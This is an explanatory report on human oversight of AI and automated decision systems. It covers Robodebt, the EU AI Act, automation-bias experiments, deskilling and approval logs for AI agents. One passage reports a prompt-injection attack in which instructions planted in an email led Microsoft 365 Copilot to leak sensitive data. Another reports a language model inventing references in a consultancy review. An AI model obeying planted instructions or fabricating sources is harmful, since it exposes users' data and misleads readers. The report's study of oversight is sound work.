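# Human oversight of AI systems: what monitoring how people interact with AI can and cannot reveal

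## What human oversight is and what records it works from

Human oversight of an AI system is the deliberate work of people assigned to watch the system and step in to reduce the harm it may do. For example, a radiologist may check an AI tool's reading of a brain scan before signing the report, or an official may review a computer's decision on a benefit claim before the letter goes out. The EU's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Much of this work depends on records of use, because overseers can't watch every user in person.

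The definition condenses a longer one from Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The word "deliberate" excludes someone who just happens to notice a wrong answer; an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Under the framework, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe, regardless of who was present. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection inside EU institutions, similarly defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, as opposed to a formality, and "effective" oversight as having a tangible good effect on outcomes.

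A person using a chatbot at home falls outside the definition. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, gives the example of patients who use mental health chatbots. They operate the system, but nobody counts them as oversight personnel. The report also summarises a talk by Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University on "everyday oversight", her term for users investigating and publicising failures that formal audits miss. These users have no assigned oversight role, but people who do have one can use their complaints as evidence.

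### Monitoring and intervention

Human oversight consists of monitoring, which is observing a system's operation and output, and intervention, which is correcting, stopping, overriding or changing the system when monitoring has shown a reason to. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to intervene, acts on that decision, and then monitors the result.

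For monitoring to work, the relevant information has to reach the overseer in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Monitoring can fail because a log arrives the day after the damage, because the overseer misses a warning on a crowded dashboard, or because a clinician mistakes a real change in an AI tool's behaviour for random variation.

To intervene, an overseer needs authority, skill, willingness, and an available action that addresses the risk. Polish job centres are an example of how these can be missing. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisors had the formal power to override it. According to the EDPS, the advisors had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Few overrides in such an office's files would therefore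 be weak evidence that the advisors agreed with the algorithm.

### Three layers, in one hospital

Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight usually needs at least three layers, which they call real-time, systemic and compliance. Their example is a hospital that uses AI to check CT scans of the head for bleeding in the brain. The tool gives each scan a probability of bleeding, highlights suspicious regions and moves urgent cases up the worklist.

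*Real-time oversight* covers one patient at a time. The reporting radiologist compares the tool's flag with the image, earlier scans and the clinical history, and can override the flag before anyone acts on it. This radiologist is both a user of the system and its overseer, which the framework allows because it describes roles rather than individuals.

*Systemic oversight* deals with many patients over weeks or months. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look at alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports and odd processing times, especially after a software update. They can recalibrate or retrain the model, change the reporting protocol, or suspend the tool. A weakness that affects one group of patients may be invisible in any single case and plain in the aggregate. (The reverse also happens: an average can hide a clinically important error.)

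*Compliance oversight* enforces rules and contracts. Regulators, accreditation bodies and compliance officers work from audit findings, adverse event notifications and negligence claims, and they can order retraining or withdraw approval.

The upper layers of oversight depend on what the lower layer records. In the hospital example, a radiologist is free to ignore a flag, and formal reporting channels cover clinically significant discrepancies where local rules require it. Unless the software also logs ignored flags, the safety team won't know how many there were.

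### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, two terms that many writers use interchangeably. In the paper, control is operational and acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. A hard dose limit on an infusion pump is control. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid future ones. An appeals process for automated decisions is oversight. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision".

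Manheim and Homewood admit that the border between oversight and control is blurry in places. In "active oversight", a person watches in real time and triggers a control when something looks wrong. A factory line with a human quality inspector at the end can count as one system that includes the inspector, or as an automated system that the inspector oversees from outside. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, which should then document it. The radiologist who overrides a flag is also a borderline case, which this report, following Gaube and colleagues, calls real-time oversight.

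The distinction still matters for anyone who works from records, because reading a log after an event cannot prevent that event. Some harm can be undone, as when a bank finds a fraudulent payment soon enough to reverse it. When the harm is permanent, a later review can only help to prevent a repeat or warn others.

Manheim and Homewood argue that every kind of oversight depends on the ability to detect failures. A log audit, they say, is only as good as its procedure for working out what happened. Reviewers miss failures because they slip up or because they don't understand that type of failure well enough to recognise it. Adding reviewers helps with slips, but not with types of failure that none of them can recognise.

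### What an interaction record contains, and who holds it

An interaction record contains the stored prompts, answers, approvals, interruptions, edits and ratings from people's use of an AI system. An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages or buying things. Its record also includes tool calls, which are the individual actions it takes through those tools.

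*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need after an agent causes harm: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. The activity log corresponds to an interaction record, but it has to cover much more than the conversation. In one attack the paper cites, security testers targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by planting malicious instructions in an email, and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The user typed nothing suspicious, so an investigator with only the user's prompts would miss the cause, which was in an email that the agent took in as context.

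The pieces of a record tend to lie with different parties. The provider is the company that develops the model or system and supplies it to others; the deployer is the company or public body that uses it in its own work. The usual division looks roughly like this:

| Part of the record | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| Prompts, uploaded files, answers | The user; the deployer, if its software keeps logs; the provider, if the model runs on its servers |
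| Standing instructions to the model (the "system prompt") | Whoever built the interface |
| Tool calls and the material they bring back | Whoever runs the agent's software |
| Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts | The provider, unless it shares it or the deployer runs the model itself |
| Approvals, interruptions, edits | Whoever runs the interface, often the deployer |
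| Ratings and complaints | Whoever runs the rating button or the help desk |
| What the user wanted, and did with the answer | The user, often with nothing in writing |

Few investigators start with all the records in the table. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues point out that they usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. The obstacles it lists include logging across distributed infrastructure and a lack of information sharing about data, model components and incidents. The NIST report uses "monitoring" more broadly than this report does, to cover any measurement of a deployed system, including whether the service stays up. A server alarm becomes part of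 human oversight when it reaches someone whose job is to act on it.

### Three different questions to ask of a record

People use these records to learn about the model's behaviour, the user's behaviour or condition, and the quality of the supervision. They can easily switch from one of these subjects to another without noticing.

In an invented example, a hospital's radiologists override 8 of every 100 flags from an AI tool in spring and 2 of every 100 in autumn. The drop could mean that the tool has improved, that the radiologists are working longer shifts and rushing, or that they have grown used to a tool that is mostly right and stopped checking. In the last case, supervision has got worse, but the safety team might take the lower count as a sign that the tool has improved. The override count is consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, someone has to reread a sample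 of the scans without seeing the tool's answers.

With a public chatbot, the user is a private person and the overseers are employees of the provider or deployer, who may never meet the user. A message that suggests despair or a plan to defraud someone is evidence about the user, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot replied well or whether anyone at the company noticed.

### Monitoring as signal detection

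All three questions involve picking out something that matters from many things that don't. Psychologists commonly describe such tasks using signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs.

The *signal* is a real problem, and everything else is *noise*. The reviewer, either a person or a classifier (a program that sorts conversations or actions into categories), flags each case or lets it pass. Flagging a real problem is a *hit*, and letting one pass is a *miss*. Flagging a harmless case is a *false alarm*, and letting one pass is a *correct rejection*.

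The rates follow from counting. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) gives the first two under the names "hit rate" and "false alarm rate":

- **Detection rate** = hits ÷ (hits + misses), the share of real problems that the reviewer catches.
- **False-positive rate** = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections), the share of harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly flags.
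- **Base rate** = (hits + misses) ÷ all cases, the share of all cases in which the problem is present.
- **Precision** = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), the share of flagged cases that are real problems.

Write *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Out of all cases, a share *d* × *b* are hits and a share *f* × (1 − *b*) are false alarms, so:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

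A detection rate is almost useless on its own, because a reviewer who flags everything catches 100% of problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, describes an overseer with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 58%. Such an overseer catches nearly every error but also rejects more than half of the correct recommendations. If half of all recommendations were wrong, its precision (the share of rejected recommendations that are actually wrong) would be 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.58), or about 63%. The same overseer's precision would be lower if errors were rarer.

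Signal detection theory separates two properties of a reviewer. *Sensitivity* is how well they can tell problems from harmless cases, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they need before they flag something. Telling staff to be more careful may only lower the criterion, which raises both hits and false alarms without improving sensitivity. A hit can also be lucky, so *Beyond Accuracy* recorded a "right-reason hit" when an overseer that rejected an error also named the requirement the error violated.

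An organisation can work out precision by reviewing the flagged cases, but the misses are scattered among the cases nobody flagged. To estimate the detection rate, it has to check a random sample of unflagged cases, or plant known errors and count how many are flagged. Both methods require a reliable verdict on each case. Later scans may provide one for a brain bleed, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an output is "unfair".

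### What leaves a trace

Only some facts about the use of an AI system leave a trace in the record. Actions generally do, if logging is switched on. A log can include the words a user typed, the command an agent ran, the button a supervisor pressed and how long the supervisor took to press it.

A user's intent is harder to determine. Ezell and colleagues note that it may not be clear from the prompt, and they contrast a request for "a concise summary" with one for a three-sentence summary. Anyone can check whether a summary has three sentences, but a reviewer has to guess what the user would have called concise. Guessing is less reliable when the possible intentions include harmful ones, since a novelist and someone planning a poisoning can ask the same question about a toxin.

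Records give only indirect evidence of whether a person understood what they approved. When an AI agent asks a person for permission to act, the log entry looks the same whether the person approved carefully or out of habit. Timing helps a little, mostly in identifying approvals given without review. A supervisor who approves 400 lines of code after one second cannot have read them, but one who takes five minutes may have been on the phone.

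The outcome of a decision may be recorded somewhere other than the interaction record. Suppose the hospital's tool finds no bleeding, the radiologist agrees, and the patient goes home. The interaction record ends with a signed report and no disagreement. If the patient collapses two days later and an ambulance takes them to another hospital, the collapse goes into that hospital's files. The first hospital may learn of it months later through a negligence claim, or never.

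## Why companies and public bodies keep people in charge, and how well reviewers catch errors

Companies and public bodies keep people in charge of automated systems mainly because people can catch errors, judge cases the designers didn't foresee, answer for decisions, and protect the rights of those affected. The evidence that people can catch errors is weaker than many policymakers assume.

Testing before release can't find every error, so someone has to watch the system in use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an AI agent might take, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford.

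Unforeseen cases call for judgement as well as attention. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits system processing a claim that involves undocumented hardship, or income records that contradict what the claimant declared. A caseworker can phone the claimant to ask, while software will usually produce an answer anyway unless its designers gave it a way to recognise unusual cases and pass them on.

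Companies can be held legally responsible for their AI systems' mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability gives companies a reason to have someone who can stop such mistakes, though the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that some organisations use human reviewers mainly to take the blame.

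The argument from rights holds even where the software is more accurate than the official it replaces, because a person wrongly refused a benefit still needs someone who will hear their objection and has the power to change the result.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides oversight between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. These measures must suit the system's risk, context and autonomy.

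The design must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

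Article 14 is stricter about systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority is easy to leave out. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A group without that power wouldn't count as oversight under a rule like Article 26(2).

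Neither article sets a minimum detection rate for overseers. Providers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't remove the bias. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list the abilities overseers must have but contain little about whether anyone can exercise them at each decision. A deployer could appoint trained reviewers with full authority, keep the logs the Act also requires, and still not know how many errors those reviewers miss.

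### Robodebt: what the removed reviewers had been doing

Between 2015 and 2020 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme used fixed rules and no AI, but it is one of the best-documented cases of an organisation removing people from a decision, because a Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel documents and witnesses) reconstructed what human review had done before and what happened after it was removed.

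For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch led only to an inquiry. According to the overview of the Commission's report in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where the discrepancy was largest and an overpayment most likely. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

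Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. It planned to apply this rule to 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. If the recipient didn't respond, couldn't explain the difference, or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights of the employment period and recalculated the benefit. But by law, the benefit depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

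In an invented example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job, claims benefits for the next 13 and correctly declares no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year without exact dates. The system spreads this over 26 fortnights, which puts A$500 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit starts to fall at A$300 of fortnightly income, the system calculates an overpayment for every fortnight she claimed, although she owes nothing. An officer with her payslips would see the mistake within minutes.

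The department had reason to expect such results. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* records a 2014 analysis, done inside the Department of Human Services, in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand. (That figure alone doesn't reveal how large the differences were, or in whose favour.)

The department made things worse by widening the search at the same time as it dropped the checks. Officers had already picked out the most promising 20,000 or so mismatches each year, and in the Commission's view those had probably yielded most of the money. Real overpayments were rarer among the remaining mismatches, so precision would have fallen even with the old checks in place.

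From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of reviews it had previously done in a year. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients had made contact, and the department used averaging when people did not respond. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

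### How the error came to light, and why the scheme went on

Complaints exposed the fault within about three months. In December 2016 and January 2017, the press reported on many people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that December. It identified the central mistake, which was using average income instead of actual fortnightly income, and objected to penalising people the department might never have reached. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017.

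Tribunal members independently reached the same conclusion. In a 2024 speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Justice Kyrou, who then headed the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, counted 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging. In about 114 others, members accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Roughly four in five of these rulings therefore went against the method, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate for the whole scheme because they cover only people who had the confidence to appeal.

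In one of the rulings, in March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge him. It treated each loss as a problem with one person's file, complied with the order in that case, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish first-tier rulings, and the department didn't mention them in later cases. Kyrou reports that in May 2018 an official advised against appealing one ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

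Other checks failed too. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, based on the available information. Department staff had given him a good deal of input, and ministers then cited his report against their critics. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the advice was never finalized.

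Two Federal Court cases in 2019, Masterton and Amato, forced the change. In November 2019, almost three years after the charities' letter, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* includes the Federal Court's 2021 observation that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing so that a court could settle the question.

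Having a person in the loop does not prevent a bad debt if that person follows a bad rule. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff carried out the steps themselves, and they too relied on tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. The older system had protected recipients by requiring officers to obtain new evidence before raising a debt. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, was therefore only partly right to take the Commission's key message to be that "There should have been a human in the loop".

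The scheme lasted because of failures higher up. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the department removed real-time oversight, and then the people responsible for systemic and compliance oversight received good evidence and didn't act on it. In her preface, available in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the ineffectiveness of the institutional checks disheartening. Many of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern these higher levels of oversight. They include creating a body with power to audit automated decisions and a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention.

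### A consultancy's report with invented sources

Companies also miss errors when they have reviewers in place. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by the consultancy Deloitte, which cost about A$440,000. It examined the computer system that helps to penalise job seekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that don't exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues.

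The department released Deloitte's corrected report in October 2025. It listed 127 references, down from 141, and no longer included an invented quotation from the Amato case, which had helped to end Robodebt. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department maintained that the findings and recommendations stood. Deloitte didn't publicly blame the model for the errors, although language models are well known for inventing references.

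At least two groups had the chance to stop this: Deloitte's own reviewers and the officials who accepted the report. How carefully either group checked the references isn't public. The errors were easy to check for, since anyone can look up a book in a library catalogue, but a reader has little reason to look up a plausible title in a long list. Rudge had a reason because he knew the field and the supposed author. One case can't show how often consultancies miss such errors, and errors caught before publication don't cause scandals.

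### Green's argument that oversight can protect the system

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a more general case against relying on reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys some 40 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and others call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them rest on the unexamined assumption that people are able to oversee algorithms.

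He finds two flaws. The first is that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight the policies require. The second follows from the first. If oversight doesn't correct a faulty algorithm, a policy that requires it only makes the algorithm look safe. An agency can then adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject, and when harm follows, both the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed off.

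Green would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Robodebt is a good test of Green's proposal. If the department had been required to produce evidence, people outside it would have seen the 2014 analysis, with its 95% figure. Public review might well have stopped the scheme, since the Commission thought an honest attempt to change the law would certainly have met parliamentary and public opposition. But the department also gave Cabinet a proposal that left out averaging and falsely stated that the way it calculated payments would not change. An agency willing to do that could mislead Green's reviewers too. Like the official at the desk, they need accurate information and must be willing to act on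 it.

Defenders of oversight could also reply that much of the evidence for Green's first flaw comes from overseers who had little chance of succeeding. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green himself describing such conditions. Speaking to the *Financial Times* about reviews of banned Gmail accounts, he said that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through. Defenders would say that agencies should give overseers more time. Green could answer that agencies buy these systems largely to save that time, and Robodebt's planned savings did depend on removing staff.

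In 2017 police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. As a middle course, the EDPS argues that when reviewers rely on a system this heavily, the deployer should presume that the system is in effect deciding by itself and apply safeguards accordingly. This would remove some of the cover that Green objects to, because a person's signature would no longer be enough for a decision to count as human.

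### What experiments have found

The most direct test of how overseers handle a discriminatory system comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair.

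Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the system.

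The decisions were experimental and affected no real applicants, so actual override rates may differ. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the result, because the participants worked in the relevant professions. A likelier explanation is that any one rejected woman may have had a weaker application, so the bias is a matter for systemic oversight.

Expertise protects only partly against automation bias. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

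For a broader view of older experiments there is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. The measure, Hedges' *g*, is roughly:

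$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the combination} - \text{average score of the better party alone}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

On average, people and AI together did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone (pooled *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). Both results can be true because the AI was often the better party, and people improved by listening to it but also overruled it when it was right.

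Across the pooled experiments, when people alone did better than the AI, combining the two tended to improve on people's results, but when the AI did better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

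The pooled experiments mostly used systems that are now several generations old, and they measured average performance on a task. A supervisor whose job is to prevent a rare disaster might be worth having even if supervision slightly lowers average performance.

Later trials in real clinics give a better impression of what people and AI can do together. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI (Hernström and colleagues, 2025). In the AI group, the software sorted scans by risk and highlighted suspicious areas, and most scans went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. It does show that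 a clinic can reduce human review and still detect more cancers, provided it gives the riskiest cases more attention.

### Whether using AI wears away the skill to check it

The experiments so far measured reviewers at one point in time. Another worry is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. If doctors who use AI become worse at the underlying task, they also become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

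The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

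Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, in examinations where the software was off, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors, such as patients' age and sex.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software, so other changes at about the same time could have caused part of the drop. For example, the centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have hurried.

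The results of examinations with AI in the second period also fit poorly with the deskilling explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without the software. If the software helps, as earlier trials suggested, the rate should have been higher. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined too much for AI to make up the difference, but a change in the patients or the pace of work would explain the figure at least as well. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The result justifies a controlled study, but it is too weak to give hospitals a number they could use in planning.

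### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on the worn-down overseer

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, extend the worry from skill to attention and judgement, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency that needs a person.

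They argue that AI agents make this worse. Users have to approve an agent's actions, judge its accuracy and anticipate side effects while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As people do less of the work themselves, they become less familiar with it and find even simple faults harder to locate.

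Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If a tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without much thought, and the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour similar summaries. The next overseer then has even less reason to look closely. They present this as a risk and don't claim to have measured it.

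Decades of research on automation support Bainbridge's irony, and the finding that people accept wrong suggestions is also solid. Lasting harm to the overseer is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for it comes partly from programmers' accounts of their own boredom and partly from early studies. One such study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it had 54 participants, and writing an essay is a different job from supervising an agent.

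They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is running. This distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. A second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that a tired reader skims explanations too, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. A third is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They consider this an assumption about future systems, whereas the legal duties and the failures exist now.

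Their remedies fall to both developers and deployers. Developers should add friction where it counts:

- The overseer records a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, which prevents the first answer from anchoring the second.
- The agent stops before a consequential step until someone has verified it, and may offer alternatives in place of a single yes or no.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so that the overseer can judge related actions side by side.
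- Software checks whatever needs no judgement, which saves human attention for the rest.

Deployers should schedule breaks for reviewers, rotate them, and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. Reviewers should not gain from approving an output, and deployers should drop volume targets. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output, so that a reviewer who misses one can be given a break or retraining.

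They concede that people may dislike systems that slow them down, that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses value once staff work to satisfy it. The Polish data also cast doubt on the value of regular practice. After the software arrived, doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If the drop in detection was deskilling, doing almost half the work unaided was not enough to prevent it, so practice may be a weaker remedy than it sounds. If the drop had some other cause, the study gives no reason to prescribe practice.

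### When human review helps

A little arithmetic shows why adding a competent reviewer can make decisions worse. Take a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, and let *b* again be the base rate of errors, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. If the reviewer reverses every decision they flag, the share of wrong decisions after review is:

$$b(1-d) + f(1-b)$$

This is lower than *b* only if *d* × *b* is greater than *f* × (1 − *b*), that is, if more than half of the reviewer's reversals are correct.

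Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 4% of good decisions. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer fixes 60 and spoils 36, so total errors fall from 100 to 76. If a better system gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 30 and spoils 38, so total errors rise from 50 to 58. A reviewer who reduces errors in one system can therefore increase them in a more accurate one. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' findings for cases where the AI outperformed the human.

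The sum counts all errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. A hospital may accept many unnecessary second looks to avoid missing one brain bleed. The sum also counts a reviewer's doubt as an immediate reversal of the decision. If doubt leads to an inquiry instead, a false alarm takes time but does much less harm. Australia's compliance officers worked this way when they asked an employer for payslips before deciding.

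Their example suggests that reviewers most need information the system lacks. The officers had payslips, Rudge knew his colleague's work, and the people in the bird experiment presumably saw things in the pictures that the software missed. A reviewer who sees only the system's answer and its reasons has little to check them against. It also helps reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the system's answer, because they then have an independent opinion to compare with it.

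This kind of review is expensive. If each Robodebt file had taken an officer two hours, 20,000 files a week would have taken 40,000 hours, or about 1,000 full-time officers. A public body that can't afford that can pursue fewer cases, as the department did before 2015, or concentrate its reviewers on the riskiest ones, as the Swedish clinics did, rather than give every file a token glance. To catch errors that show up only across many cases, such as discrimination or a faulty formula, it needs someone to study samples of decisions, complaints and successful appeals, with the authority to suspend the system while they investigate.

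## What approvals and interruptions reveal about people who supervise AI agents

People supervise AI agents mainly by approving actions beforehand and by interrupting the agent when something looks wrong. Software can log both, so companies have plenty of data on them. The logs show what people clicked but not whether they had checked anything first. The best evidence on whether people check comes from experiments with planted errors.

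### How an approval prompt works

An approval prompt is an agent's request for a person's permission before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can show one before it runs a command that might change something. In an example from Anthropic, the prompt contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and four answers. The user can say yes, say yes and not be asked about similar commands again, say yes and let an automated reviewer judge later actions, or say no. The user can also add a comment to a plain yes or no.

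When a user answers "Don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), Claude Code saves the answer as a rule for every later session in the same project. Someone who gives this answer in March may have authorised hundreds of actions in April without seeing any of them. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt.

An organisation can have these decisions sent to its own logging system. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes the log for Cowork, another of the company's agents. The log records whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or the agent started it automatically under existing permissions. Each entry also includes the time, session, user and tool name, but has no field for whether the user read the request.

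Claude Code can record how long the agent waited for an answer but does not do so by default, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*. The default settings also omit the details of commands, so an administrator may learn that a developer accepted a shell command at 3.14 p.m. but not which command it was.

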